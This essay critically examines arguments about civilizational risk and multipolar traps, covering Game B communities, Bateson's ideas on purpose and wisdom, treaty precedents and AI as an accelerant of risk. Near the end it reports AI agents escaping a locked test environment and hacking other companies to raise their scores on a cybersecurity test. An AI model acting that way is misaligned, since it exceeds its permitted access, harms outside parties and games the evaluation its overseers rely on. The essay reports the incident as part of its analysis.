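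The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped found game theory, had already warned in a 1955 essay that new technologies affected the earth as a whole and that people could no longer escape the consequences by expanding into new territory. Nielsen quotes the essay at length.

### Does the risk have to end in catastrophe?

The mathematics of repeated risk shows what would justify a word as strong as "inexorably". If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the chances of a final catastrophe in each successive year, given that none has happened yet, then the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ). Schmachtenberger gives no figures, so the ones in this table are invented for illustration. In each case the risk starts at 0.1% a year, and any change comes in steps at the end of each decade.

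| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 50 years | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of never having a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 0 |
| Doubles every decade | 73% | about 3 in a million | 0 |
| Halves every decade | 98% | 98% | 98% |

In the top row, a small constant yearly risk is enough to end any civilization eventually, although the chance of survival takes nearly 700 years to fall to a half. Schmachtenberger's argument therefore doesn't need the risk to grow exponentially. The bottom row is a problem for him, because the total risk stays small over any length of time if the yearly risk falls fast enough.

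A civilization has a chance of avoiding catastrophe forever only if its yearly risks add up to a finite total, and a falling risk does not guarantee this. Suppose the risk is 0.1% a year in the first century, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on. The total still grows without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain. However, the chance that it has happened would take almost 60,000 years to reach 50%, and a civilization with that much time might find a better solution.

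So the argument depends on a premise missing from the essay, that the risk won't fall fast enough. Growing power to do harm is a reason to fear that it won't, but does not prove it, because the chance of catastrophe also depends on how well people guard against it.

Bostrom discusses a very similar idea more carefully in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He hypothesizes that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its present condition, in which policing and global governance are limited and people's motives vary widely. He leaves open whether this is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He also notes that the hypothesis doesn't imply doom, since people may change that condition or find a defence that closes the vulnerability.

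Schmachtenberger also appeals to history, because he thinks all earlier civilizations failed in related ways. Bostrom, however, finds no civilization that appears to have been destroyed by its own inventions, though he says many peoples lost their civilizations to inventions made elsewhere. The Byzantine Empire, one of Schmachtenberger's examples, fell in 1453 to an Ottoman army with heavy cannon, which illustrates the danger of losing an arms race rather than the danger of self-destruction.

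In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) model whether risk rises or falls as societies develop. They argue that once any dangerous technology exists, technological stagnation is also dangerous, because further progress may bring protective technologies sooner and richer societies may be willing to spend more on safety. They conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

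*Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of earlier work on the model, explains that the result depends heavily on assumptions. In the version it examines, the yearly risk is proportional to *C*^ε / *H*^β, where *C* is the production of consumption goods and *H* is the production of safety. If ε and β are both 1, doubling consumption doubles the risk, and doubling safety halves it. If ε is 2 and β is 1, doubling both doubles the risk. Nobody has good evidence for the real values. In an early version of the paper, Aschenbrenner allowed that an eventual catastrophe might be unavoidable under some conditions. According to *Summary*, a digest of his argument, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that the worst risks probably come from technology, not consumption, and that without the link to consumption the model gives little reason to expect them to fall.

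Schmachtenberger would also object to the "planner" in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, who weighs safety against consumption for society as a whole. His argument about rivalry is that no such planner exists. If he is right, a society could be rich enough to afford safety and still not spend the money on it. The model supports the claim that risk can fall more strongly than the claim that it will.

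### The ozone layer and the bomb

Countries have sometimes cooperated while remaining rivals. In the 1970s and 1980s scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many fridges and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Each country stood to gain if it kept making CFCs while others stopped. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase them out, and every country has since joined. Members restricted trade in CFCs with outsiders, and richer members paid poorer ones to switch. Countries have phased out about 99% of the substances the treaty controls, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned gas had risen. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

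The countries and chemical companies involved never stopped competing, so this is a clear counterexample to the idea that rivalry and powerful technology must together ruin whatever people share. It was also a favourable case, because a few companies made most of the CFCs, substitutes soon became available, and anyone with the right instruments could detect cheating in the air. Biological weapons were harder to monitor. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention that banned them, but secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Schmachtenberger expects the same of treaties on AI weapons, since each side fears that the other will cheat. The two treaties suggest that the outcome depends a good deal on whether rivals can check on one another.

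CFCs also fit his account of narrow solutions. Engineers introduced them around 1930 to replace poisonous refrigerants, and many of their later replacements turned out to be strong greenhouse gases. But the main replacements warm the climate less than CFCs did, so in this case correcting a mistake did not create a bigger one. In 2016 governments extended the treaty to cut these replacements as well.

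Nuclear restraint is weaker evidence. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and Bostrom partly credits treaties with keeping the number of nuclear states to nine. The number of warheads has fallen by more than four-fifths from the Cold War peak of about 70,000. Still, he thinks humanity has been lucky, particularly because nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to make. He expects that many cities would have been destroyed if anyone could make one from glass, metal and a battery.

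The absence of nuclear war since 1945 doesn't rule out a serious danger. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the world would have had a 44% chance of getting through the 81 years to 2026 without one. At 5% a year, that chance would have been under 2%. The record is therefore evidence against the highest estimates, but it is weak evidence about whether the risk is low enough to accept for centuries.

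### Fixing one risk at a time

Schmachtenberger replies that such cases leave the underlying generator function in place. Rutt pressed him on this with what he called a moderate argument, though not necessarily his own. Governments could tax carbon at $50 a ton, rising by $10 a year to $200, put a 200% tax on advertising, and charge a tariff on goods from countries that refused to tax carbon. Schmachtenberger called such reform formally impossible. He argued that companies that lose from a law will pay to change it, and that countries outside the scheme will trade with one another and grow faster. These are good reasons to expect resistance, but they don't prove that reform is impossible, and the European Union's carbon charge on imports is a version of Rutt's tariff.

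He made a stronger, more general point when he told Future Thinkers that solving problems such as ocean dead zones or plastic one by one would delay collapse by a year at most. Whether this is roughly right depends on how the risk changes over time. If the annual risk doubles every decade, a reform that halves it in every future year means that it reaches each level ten years later. If the annual risk is constant at 0.2%, halving it raises the average wait for a catastrophe from 500 years to 1,000.

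New dangers can also cancel out steady progress on old ones. If each decade brings a technology that adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk, and people halve the risk from every existing technology in each decade that follows, the total climbs towards 0.2% a year and stays there. A catastrophe still comes eventually, even though the risk from each technology keeps shrinking. To escape, people would need fewer or milder new dangers, or protections that work against many dangers at once. This is the strongest argument for attacking generator functions, and it doesn't depend on catastrophe being near.

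Von Neumann accepted much of the diagnosis but rejected that remedy. In the passage Nielsen quotes, von Neumann calls it unreasonable to expect a cure-all and puts his hope in "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". The disagreement is partly about speed, since small decisions can work only if people make them faster than new dangers arrive. But small decisions can also add up to general protection. Governments that build a system for inspecting laboratories after one scare can use it for the next, even if they compete with one another.

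### Accidents and people who want destruction

Premise 7, that all human-made risks come from two sources, is the easiest to test because one exception would refute it. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a guide to Bostrom's paper, describes one of his imaginary cases, in which a physics experiment sets off a reaction that converts the whole planet into "strange matter". The cause is bad luck rather than a failure to coordinate, since the accident could happen in a world with one government, one laboratory and no competition. It also doesn't depend on people having made the planet more fragile by building too many complicated things.

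Less exotic accidents raise the same problem. Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive to control mice unintentionally created a far deadlier form of mousepox, a virus related to smallpox. Nielsen mentions this case and worries that someone could do the same with a human disease. Laboratories often compete for money and prestige, and Schmachtenberger could reply that this makes them careless, but careful people working without rivals can still be mistaken. Schmachtenberger acknowledges in *Critical Factors* that failures of AI, biotechnology or nanotechnology could be "accidentally existential".

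People who want mass destruction for its own sake don't fit well either. Nielsen cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that sought weapons to kill nearly everyone. Schmachtenberger defines rivalry as trying to get ahead at others' expense, and someone who hopes to die along with everybody else isn't trying to get ahead. Schmachtenberger suggested to Rutt that modern society lets isolated people become dangerous without anyone noticing. That may be true, but isolation is a different cause from competition and would need a different remedy.

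He could defend the premise by falling back on premise 6, since every accident and atrocity involves people with more power than wisdom. But this is true of almost any human-made disaster, so it wouldn't help a laboratory inspector decide what to look for. He could instead add the third function from the interview with Rutt, that breaking things is easier than building them and that harms are hard to foresee. This covers accidents much better, but it means the essay's two functions were not enough, and the third would remain even if all rivalry ended. *Critical Factors* makes the more modest claim that "[almost] all" catastrophic risks share the same generator functions. This claim is consistent with the strange-matter experiment, but once he allows exceptions, removing the generator functions no longer guarantees safety, and people would still have to deal with some risks one at a time.

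## What the writers propose: Game B, the third attractor and restraint

Schmachtenberger thinks people have to remove the generator functions themselves, and Game B is the most ambitious proposal for doing so. It grew out of a failed political party. In Denizen's *Game B with Jim Rutt and Jordan Hall*, Rutt recalls that in 2012 he wrote a 64-page paper on what was wrong with society and sent it first to Hall, whom he knew from the Santa Fe Institute. That September, eight or nine people met in Staunton, Virginia, and decided to found a party, although they knew nothing about running one. They met every six weeks, and by the end of the year they had 25 or 30 core members and a list of reforms that included a basic income and an end to the war on drugs.

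They called it the Emancipation Party. Hall drew it on a whiteboard with a ramp leading up to it, and the ramp became Game B. On The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt credits Hall with first using "Game A" and "Game B" in this sense. Over the next few meetings, most of the group decided that new laws would change too little and lost interest in the party. They turned to what Rutt calls a new "civilization-level social operating system".

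Then they fell out because some wanted to redesign institutions, while others thought people should first work on themselves, for example through meditation. Rutt found it ironic that people who hoped to rebuild civilization couldn't hold together a community of at most a hundred. He says they never discussed how to govern themselves and assumed that governance would somehow emerge. He told everyone to go into "spore mode", scattering like fern spores until conditions improved. Hall, Schmachtenberger and Landry kept developing the theory. In 2018 the term "Game B" caught on online, and a Facebook group that Rutt had set up for the old members grew to several thousand.

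### What Hall means by Game A

In an early episode of The Jim Rutt Show, Hall describes Game A as a contest for power in which people take risks they know to be reckless, because they expect to lose if they don't. He adds that technology breaks the feedback loops that keep bodies and their surroundings in balance. This closely resembles Bateson's writing, though by then the vocabulary was familiar to anyone who had read any cybernetics.

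Hall told Denizen that Game A began when farming societies found ways to organise far more people than could know one another. Foragers seldom lived in groups of more than 150, a figure called Dunbar's number after the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who argued that people can't keep track of many more relationships than that. In a small band everyone deals with everyone else repeatedly, so people rarely gain by cheating. Suppose that two neighbours gain 3 each from an honest exchange and 1 each if both cheat, and that someone who cheats an honest neighbour gains 5. Cheating once brings an extra 2. If the victim never trusts the cheat again, every later exchange brings the cheat 1 instead of 3, so the cheat loses the extra 2 the next time they meet. Someone who cheats a stranger they will never meet again keeps it.

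Hall concludes that people in larger groups drift towards always cheating. Societies with formal hierarchies can grow past this limit, absorb the smaller groups around them and then race against one another.

The threshold is much less sharp than he makes it sound. In 2021 Patrik Lindenfors and colleagues repeated the calculation from primate brains and got ranges that ran from a handful of people to about 500. Some of the groups Ostrom studied had thousands of members and still kept to rules they had written themselves, so memory is not the only way to make sure that cheating has consequences later.

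### Small communities that multiply

Game B is harder to define, partly because Hall deliberately offers several definitions. He thinks that anyone who settles on one will stop thinking. One definition is "a meta-protocol for hyper-collaboration", meaning that people work on parts of the same problem without anyone directing them, and find one another's results when they need them. A wiki compiled by enthusiasts lists four features of Game B: it organises itself, works as a network, has no centre and stays stable for long periods. Long-term stability is a result that everybody wants, and the list does not explain how to achieve it.

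Rutt is more concrete. He wants people to found settlements called proto-Bs, with about 150 residents each and at most about 1,500. Each would have a "membrane", meaning rules about who and what may enter or leave. A settlement might provide its own basic health care and send patients to an ordinary hospital for the rest. The settlements would differ on purpose. One could share all its income, another some and a third none. They would also trade, perhaps in their own currency, and make it easy for residents to move between them and bring what they had learned. Arrangements that worked would spread. Rutt says this distinguishes proto-Bs from ecovillages, which he regards as one-offs. He would pay for the housing with real estate investment trusts, an ordinary Game A device for pooling investors' money, according to Mindplex's *Jim Rutt Explains How Housing Might Work In “Proto B” Communities*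 (2023).

Hall's version, "civium", starts from research on cities. As a city grows, its income and inventions grow faster than its population, but so do crime and disease. Hall said on The Jim Rutt Show that people crowd together because they have thought best together in person. He expects that once online meetings are good enough, people will be able to live in small places and still think with millions of others.

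In the early conversation on The Jim Rutt Show, Hall uses invented numbers to explain why Game B would displace Game A. He gives Game A a power of 1,000,000, which rises by 100,000 each period, and Game B a power of 10,000, which grows by 10% each period. Game B overtakes Game A in the 71st period. But 100,000 is 10% of a million, so both start out growing at the same rate. Game B catches up only because Hall compounds its growth while adding a fixed amount to Game A, even though he describes Game A's technology as accelerating. If Game A also compounded at 10%, it would always be a hundred times as powerful as Game B. At 8%, it would keep its lead for 250 periods.

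He expects Game B to grow faster because he thinks bonuses and bosses stifle creative work, and there is some evidence that they do. But a community that has to out-innovate its rivals is under the same pressure as Alexander's rats, and may have to give up whatever slows it down, starting with things like long meetings and shared childcare.

### A village in British Columbia

Mike Gilliland and Euvie Ivanova, the hosts of Future Thinkers, joined an incubator that Rutt's circle ran for proto-Bs. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 018*, they describe their plan for a "smart village" on 107 acres in the mountains of British Columbia. About twelve people would move in at first, and the village would never have more than 50 adults. Newcomers would stay for a trial period of a few months, or ideally a full year, because a Canadian winter changes people's moods. Residents would meet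 regularly in a circle to settle grievances, and would add formal rules as the village grew. Most would initially support themselves by working online, which, as Rutt pointed out, restricted the village to a fairly elite group. The founders wanted to borrow two million Canadian dollars.

They reached their initial funding target and bought land in the summer of 2021, according to Future Thinkers' *Smart Village*. The project is now on a different site, 400 acres near the town of Clearwater that came with a caravan park and a golf course. In mid-2026 Future Thinkers was taking camping bookings, had closed its work-stay programme and was looking for private investors. The project is a respectable rural business with ambitions, but it is still far from being a network of settlements that trade with one another. Rutt died the same year. He was working on a book about Game B "right up to the end",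 according to Life Itself's *In Memoriam Jim Rutt*.

Israel's kibbutzim have tried something similar for much longer. Rutt studied their admission rules, and told Gilliland and Ivanova that open admission had been a catastrophe and that a trial period of three months to a year seemed to work best. Since 1910 Israelis have founded about 270 kibbutzim, most of them within his size range, with federations that pool money and run joint businesses. They influenced Israel's farming and politics far out of proportion to their numbers. Yet fewer than 2% of Israelis live in them, and after a debt crisis in the 1980s most gave up equal pay, partly because skilled members could earn more by leaving. The kibbutzim show that small communities can last for generations and cooperate, but they have not grown to replace the society around them, and they had state support for much of that time.

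### Anti-rivalrous goods and the third attractor

Game B writers want an economy in which one person's gain also benefits others. Hall's example of something "anti-rivalrous" is calculus. It took great effort to invent but takes far less to pass on, and one person learning it doesn't leave less for others.

An incentive of this kind might arise among a hundred orchards that could all use a program that predicts frost. The program would cost £50,000 to write and save each orchard £2,000, so no grower would pay for it alone. If each paid £500, each would come out £1,500 ahead. Anybody who later improved the program would improve it for all of them, so growers would want their neighbours to use it. But a grower would do better still by letting the other 99 pay and copying the result. The growers could prevent this by voting for a levy on every orchard and then giving the program away.

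The arrangement depends on the levy, an ordinary rule of the kind governments already use to fund research. Letting people copy a program freely settles who may use it, but they can still quarrel over who pays for it. They can also still use what they have learned to compete. Armies on every side used calculus to aim their guns, and Newton and Leibniz fought bitterly over the credit for inventing it. Every proto-B also needs land and water, which can't be copied.

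Schmachtenberger's "third attractor" is about power more than goods. An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. He thinks civilization is heading either for catastrophe, because nobody can control its technology, or for rule by an authority strong enough to control everything. The third attractor is a future that avoids both.

DNA made to order shows what this would require. A customer could order pieces of a dangerous virus and assemble them, and if no one checks the orders, someone may eventually do so. A government that watched every biologist could prevent this, but it could also use the cameras against its critics. A middle course would be a law requiring every supplier to check orders against a list of dangerous sequences. Independent inspectors would send decoy orders and publish the results, and customers could appeal to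 a court. Many of the largest suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009. One reason to make screening compulsory is that their competitors can now avoid the cost.

The idea is useful as a pair of tests for a proposal. People who fear a pandemic have to ask what a future government might do with their safeguards, and people who fear the government have to ask who will catch the poisoner. The tests don't settle how much surveillance to accept. The word "attractor" also implies more than anyone has shown. It suggests that a society would settle into this state without help, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl, but inspectors need budgets every year and courts need defending.

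### The Sabbath

Schmachtenberger sees law as one of the main ways to bind a multipolar trap, because it changes everyone's payoffs at once. His example is the Sabbath. The Hebrew Bible prescribes death for working on the seventh day, which seems out of proportion. He interprets the rule as a defence against a race. A family that worked every day would get ahead of its neighbours, who would have to do the same to keep up, and soon nobody would rest.

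Suppose ten shops share £7,000 of trade a week, whichever days they open. If they all close on Saturdays, each takes £700 and every owner has a day off. If one owner then opens on Saturdays, he takes £10 a week from each of the other nine shops and earns £90 more. If he values the day off at £50, he will open. When the others follow, each is back to £700 a week and has lost the day off. A fine above £40 would keep him closed if he was sure to be caught, and nobody would pay it if every shop stayed closed.

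The Bible gives an example of enforcement. In the fifth century BC Nehemiah, the governor of Jerusalem, found people treading grapes and selling food on the Sabbath. Traders from Tyre, who did not share the law, were selling them fish. He had the city gates shut before the Sabbath began and threatened the merchants who camped outside. Even a commandment from God had to be enforced, and foreign competitors were part of the problem, as they are when countries tax carbon.

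But penalties can't explain everything about the Sabbath. For many centuries, Jews gave up income to keep it while they had no state of their own and their competitors worked on Saturdays. The Bible's reasons for the law are that God rested after creating the world and that the Israelites had been slaves in Egypt. No one knows whether fear of a competitive race had anything to do with its origin. Schmachtenberger's reading explains why a shared day of rest is hard to keep and why a law helps. Vervaeke could fairly say that people also kept the rule, despite losing income, because it meant something to them.

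### Bateson's remedies

In his London lecture, Bateson recommended humility, more as a conclusion from science than as a virtue. He argued that a part of a system can't control the whole. Even Goebbels, he said, needed spies to find out how Germans were reacting to his propaganda and then had to adjust it in response, so the control ran in both directions.

Bateson also thought individuals could correct some of the narrowness of conscious purpose through dreams, poetry, making or enjoying art, and "the best of religion", because the whole person takes part in all of them. He was cautious about the psychedelic drugs that many in his audience admired. He said that simply letting unconscious material pour out would replace one partial view of oneself with another. He wanted people to combine the conscious and unconscious views, which he admitted was harder.

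Hall sounds most like Bateson when he talks about humility. On The Jim Rutt Show he compares it to the state of a skilled hunter who has moved from the desert to the jungle and can't yet tell whether a sound means food or danger. The hunter listens to everything because he doesn't know what matters. When Hall returned to the show for *EP 223 Jordan Hall on Cities, Civiums, and Becoming Christian* (2024), Rutt introduced him as a baptised Christian and said that Hall's thinking about cities had partly informed his conversion.

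None of this would help Mr Smith in the boardroom, who may love poetry and still have to vote for the factory. But Bateson had another remedy, which his admirers mention less often. In "Ecology and Flexibility in Urban Civilization", reprinted in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, he advised planners to protect flexibility, which he defined as uncommitted potential for change. An acrobat on a high wire stays up only while his arms are free to move. Similarly, a city with a reservoir twice the size it needs can survive a drought, unless developers build enough houses to use all the water. Bateson accepted that the planner's recommendations must be "tyrannical" in forbidding people to use up this slack, so that they stay free to change most other things.

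### Going to market and buying bread

Nora Bateson distrusts goals much more than her father did in that essay. At a round table that The Great Simplification recorded in April 2026, she said the usual impulse is to imagine a utopia and work backwards to the steps. The utopia then acts "like a thief", she said, because it takes away every possibility that nobody had imagined. She has lived in several intentional communities that ended disastrously. People start an ecovillage, discover that each had a different one in mind, and begin to resent one another. Eventually some want to leave, and a community built on permanent commitment has no good way to let them.

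She illustrated the alternative with a point of grammar. Someone who goes to market *to* buy bread has failed if there is none, but someone who goes to market *and* buys bread may come home without any and still have met a neighbour or seen something new. The example charmingly restates her father's argument, but getting the bread still matters to a parent with hungry children.

Hagens pressed her and two of her colleagues on people who exploit others. Jonathan Goldsmith, a psychotherapist, answered that such people find nothing to exploit in a warm data lab, and Lucas Jackson, a farmer, added that anyone who meets one can move to another group. Moving is easy at an evening event but much harder for someone who has sold a house to join a village, which is why Rutt cares so much about trial periods.

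Nora Bateson also thinks that rotas for chores help to break communities up, because people start keeping score and each holds back in case the others do. She would rather people noticed when someone was tired and took over. Hagens wondered whether, in a group of ten, the one generous person would end up with all the chores. "For a while," she replied, until the others learned to see what was happening. People often do learn this in a family or among old friends, but in a village of 150 many will never be in the kitchen when someone is tired, so a rota may be the kindest way to help that person.

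### Planning an escape from planning

If conscious purpose does damage by pursuing goals without seeing the whole system, then redesigning a civilization looks like the largest example yet. Game B's founders have a goal, and they are part of the system they want to replace. Bateson would probably have questioned their plan, as he questioned Adam's plan to stack boxes to reach the apple in his retelling of the Eden story.

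One of their three replies is to set constraints and leave the rest open. The Sabbath is such a constraint, since it forbids work on one day and does not prescribe how to live on the other six. This approach has a precedent in Bateson's own circle. In the early 1940s Margaret Mead warned that planners who treat people as means to a blueprint end up with a manipulated society, whatever the blueprint promised, and Bateson wrote an essay developing her point.

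Another reply is to treat every model as provisional. Rutt told Denizen that Game B's theories are certainly wrong in part and perhaps altogether. Members of the Facebook group have argued at length over whether to say "design", "garden" or "grow", and Rutt is wary of "design" because it suggests engineering. Gardeners respond to what comes up, but they also have purposes, so changing the word makes a difference only if people agree in advance on what would make them end something they have started.

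The most substantial reply is to experiment on a small scale. A proto-B that fails harms a few dozen people, who knew the risk, and teaches others something. Hall hopes practice will at least "fail interestingly". He also warns that communities tend to imitate whatever looks good in a brochure, so outsiders should check the results. Even honest experiments would leave a large gap, however, because one settlement can show whether 150 people can share a kitchen and raise children together, but not what ten thousand settlements would do when two of them want the same river. Schmachtenberger's account of rivalry is about that larger situation.

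The opposite criticism is that people who refuse to plan leave every trap in place. In the 2024 round table on The Great Simplification, Weyler argued that treating climate change as a problem to solve with wind turbines and electric cars is linear thinking, and that emissions had risen in each of the past twenty years despite annual conferences. Emissions fell in 2020, and in any case the fair comparison is with what they would have been without the turbines. Weyler proposed asking instead how ecosystems change. But they change partly through mass starvation, and people may reasonably want to plan to avoid that.

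Nora Bateson responds to the demand for speed by arguing that the search for a formula that works everywhere belongs to the mechanical thinking that caused the trouble. She wants her work to spread "more like mycelia and less like McDonald's", with each group growing out of the last and resembling none of the others. Hagens sympathised but called this a quandary, because he thinks very little time is left. In Alexander's lake example, her method might well make people better neighbours, but each would still save $299 by switching off the filter unless they also agreed on inspections and fines.

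Gregory Bateson's argument is against pursuing a goal while ignoring the other effects of doing so, not against having goals. People can make that mistake with a constraint as easily as with a blueprint. Prohibition and the Montreal Protocol are both examples of constraints, but the protocol has been easier to adjust. Its members meet every year, take advice from standing panels of scientists, and have repeatedly tightened its limits. Americans who saw the harm Prohibition was doing had to amend the constitution to end it, which they did nearly fourteen years after it began.

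## AI as a stronger pursuer of narrow goals

Schmachtenberger's account of the Sabbath comes from *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (Schmachtenberger and Hagens, 2023), a conversation about what AI would do to a civilization already in trouble. When Hagens suggested that AI might need its own Sabbath, Schmachtenberger replied that almost all law is restraint of that kind.

He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. By this definition a slime mould has a little, and people have a kind that lets them keep improving their tools. Most goals are narrow because they concern only some people, for a limited time, and a few measures are enough to show success. The harm from pursuing them falls on whatever they leave out, even if nobody intends it. His example is an agency tasked with ending hunger. Its budget depends on how many people it feeds, so it promotes fertilisers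 and pesticides that raise harvests, even if they also kill pollinators and create dead zones at sea.

Schmachtenberger illustrates how far a machine can outdo people at a narrow goal with a Google program that taught itself chess in a few hours and beat the strongest conventional program. He exaggerates the details, since the program, AlphaZero, trained on about 44 million games rather than the trillion he claims, and it drew most of its games against the conventional program, Stockfish, but no human player could have come close to its level of play.

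AI also differs from earlier tools because it helps people make and use nearly all the others. It can help them develop drones, medicines, advertising and the chips that run more AI. A program that searches for new medicines can also search for poisons. Schmachtenberger therefore calls AI an "accelerant" of every risk in the metacrisis. He also fears a future system that pursues its own goals, but his main argument doesn't depend on one, because even a perfectly obedient AI would worsen these risks if it served competing companies and armies.

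He grants that AI could help cure cancers or save energy. He expects the harms to outweigh such benefits because of who gets to build it. Developers who concentrate on the opportunity reach the market first and can spend their profits on lobbying. Those who study the risks spend their money on safety, or decide not to build at all and lose their influence. He points to OpenAI, which began as a non-profit concerned with safety and became a commercial competitor, and to Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI over safety and then took $300 million from Google. (He wrongly calls OpenAI a wholly owned subsidiary of Microsoft, which was a large investor.)

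### Wisdom in Schmachtenberger and in Bateson

Schmachtenberger thinks that only wisdom can direct this much intelligence safely. He describes wisdom as perceiving wholes, and intelligence as picking out what is relevant to a goal. Wisdom, he says, always involves restraint. He also describes it as the difference between what a calculation over all the known measures recommends and what a person should do. A government could add inequality, carbon and a hundred other measures to GDP and still destroy something that nobody had thought to count. In the conversation with Hagens, he credits much of this view to Bohm and McGilchrist.

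This closely matches Bateson's contrast between conscious purpose and wisdom. Conscious purpose also selects what is relevant to getting what one wants, while wisdom, as he defined it, is knowledge of the larger interactive system. Both men think the error begins in perception, before anyone decides what to do, and that powerful tools make it dangerous.

But people can state and check much of the knowledge Bateson had in mind. For example, an entomologist could test a farmer's belief that wasps keep his caterpillars down. Wisdom in Schmachtenberger's sense covers what the known measures don't capture, so two people who both claim to have it may be unable to settle a disagreement. His third description doesn't help them, because to apply it they would already have to know what they should do.

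Schmachtenberger's definition of wisdom includes restraint, but Bateson's does not. Someone who understands an oak wood might leave it alone or cull the deer that eat the saplings. Schmachtenberger's definition also covers values. The Consilience Project's *Development in Progress* (August 2024) equates wisdom largely with working out which goals are good. Bateson's definition mostly concerns how a system will respond when disturbed. An ecologist could predict everything a dam would do to a river and still not know whether the electricity was worth it.

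Bateson was describing human awareness, while intelligence as Schmachtenberger describes it requires no awareness. This makes Schmachtenberger's version easier to apply to AI, but Bateson's can be extended to AI if the harm comes from selecting by purpose rather than from being conscious. Bateson was glad that Mr Smith could not entirely leave his wider concerns outside the boardroom, but a program that pursued only the company's aims would have no such concerns.

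### The plough and the people who refuse it

Schmachtenberger does not think wise people can simply decline a dangerous technology, and illustrates this with a story about the plough. Some hunters who believe in the spirit of the buffalo refuse to plough, because they couldn't keep that belief while castrating a buffalo and whipping it across a field all day. Their neighbours plough, grow more food, survive bad winters and have more children. Once the two groups compete, the hunters lose unless they adopt the plough or something equally powerful. He admits that it didn't happen exactly this way anywhere.

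The hunters could lose even if their population never shrank. If two groups of 1,000 people grew by 0.5% and 1% a year, the second would have 2.7 times as many people as the first after 200 years. The difference would matter only if they fought or wanted the same land.

The claim is therefore weaker than the word "obligatory" suggests. Schmachtenberger mentions Genghis Khan as a conqueror with better technology, but the Mongols were herders who overran societies with far more ploughs. Their horses and powerful bows fit his proviso about something equally powerful, but this means that no particular invention was compulsory. He also mentions the Amish as an extreme case of rejecting technology. More than 400,000 of them now live in North America, and their numbers double about every twenty years. They can refuse tractors and still flourish because the United States protects their farms from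 anyone who might take them. Schmachtenberger could fairly reply that the Amish have little say in what happens to AI.

The Consilience Project's essay *Technology is Not Values Neutral* (2022) makes the same argument about smartphones. Owning one was optional at first, but became "effectively obligatory" as others organised their lives around them. The essay also claims that tools change what people value. In its account, ploughing raised the status of men because it needed upper-body strength, and driving oxen made it hard to worship animals, so religion moved towards gods who gave people dominion over nature. There is some evidence for the effect on men's status. In 2013 the economists Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn found that people whose ancestors used the plough hold less equal views about women today. The claim about religion is more doubtful, since the Aztecs and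 Incas built empires with powerful gods and no animal-drawn ploughs.

Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, notes that philosophers of technology already widely reject the idea that tools are neutral. He says it is less clear whether talk of values "in" a technology is a figure of speech or a factual claim. The Consilience Project's example of the bathroom scale can be read as factual, because researchers could test whether owning one makes people care more about their weight. The project reports that anorexia is more common where scales are widely available, but this alone can't show that scales cause it. Its remedy, "axiological design", is for designers to treat such effects on users as part of the job from the start.

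*Development in Progress* includes an example of a harmful technology that stopped being compulsory. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that adding lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Lead damages children's brains, and the essay cites an estimate that lead poisoning still caused 5.5 million deaths from heart disease in 2019. Carmakers and refiners built their products around the additive for decades, but countries gradually banned leaded petrol for cars, the last in 2021. A century is a very long time for such a correction, but countries could make it while still competing with each other. The bans required other ways to prevent knocking and rules that covered every refiner at once.

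### The calls for slower AI in 2026

The companies that build AI may be the best example of obligatory adoption. Nolan (2026) reported in June that Claude, Anthropic's model, was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's software, and that its engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as they once had. More code doesn't always mean more progress, but a rival that wrote everything by hand would probably fall behind. At the same time, Anthropic warned that AI might soon improve itself with little human involvement and urged an industry-wide pause, while preparing to sell shares to the public.

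On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training its models.

A week later, employees of the leading developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the total soon passed 1,200 and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The signatories wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive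 pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). They asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a stop or a pause.

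This looks very much like what Schmachtenberger described in 2023. People who understood the danger better than almost anyone said they couldn't slow down alone, and kept working. But the letter doesn't show whether they were in a trap, or what kind. The table lists invented payoffs for a lab with one rival, in two situations that look alike from outside.

| The lab | Its rival | Payoff to the lab in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff to the lab in an assurance game |
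|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Slows | 3 | 4 |
| Races | Slows | 4 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 1 |
| Slows | Races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab gains 1 by racing, whatever its rival does. Proof that the rival has slowed down doesn't change this, so the labs need a penalty for racing that is greater than 1 and certain to be enforced. In the assurance game, a lab does better to slow down once it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so, so reliable inspections might be enough. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* says that collective pacing would need a way to verify that everyone was keeping to the agreement, which is true in both games.

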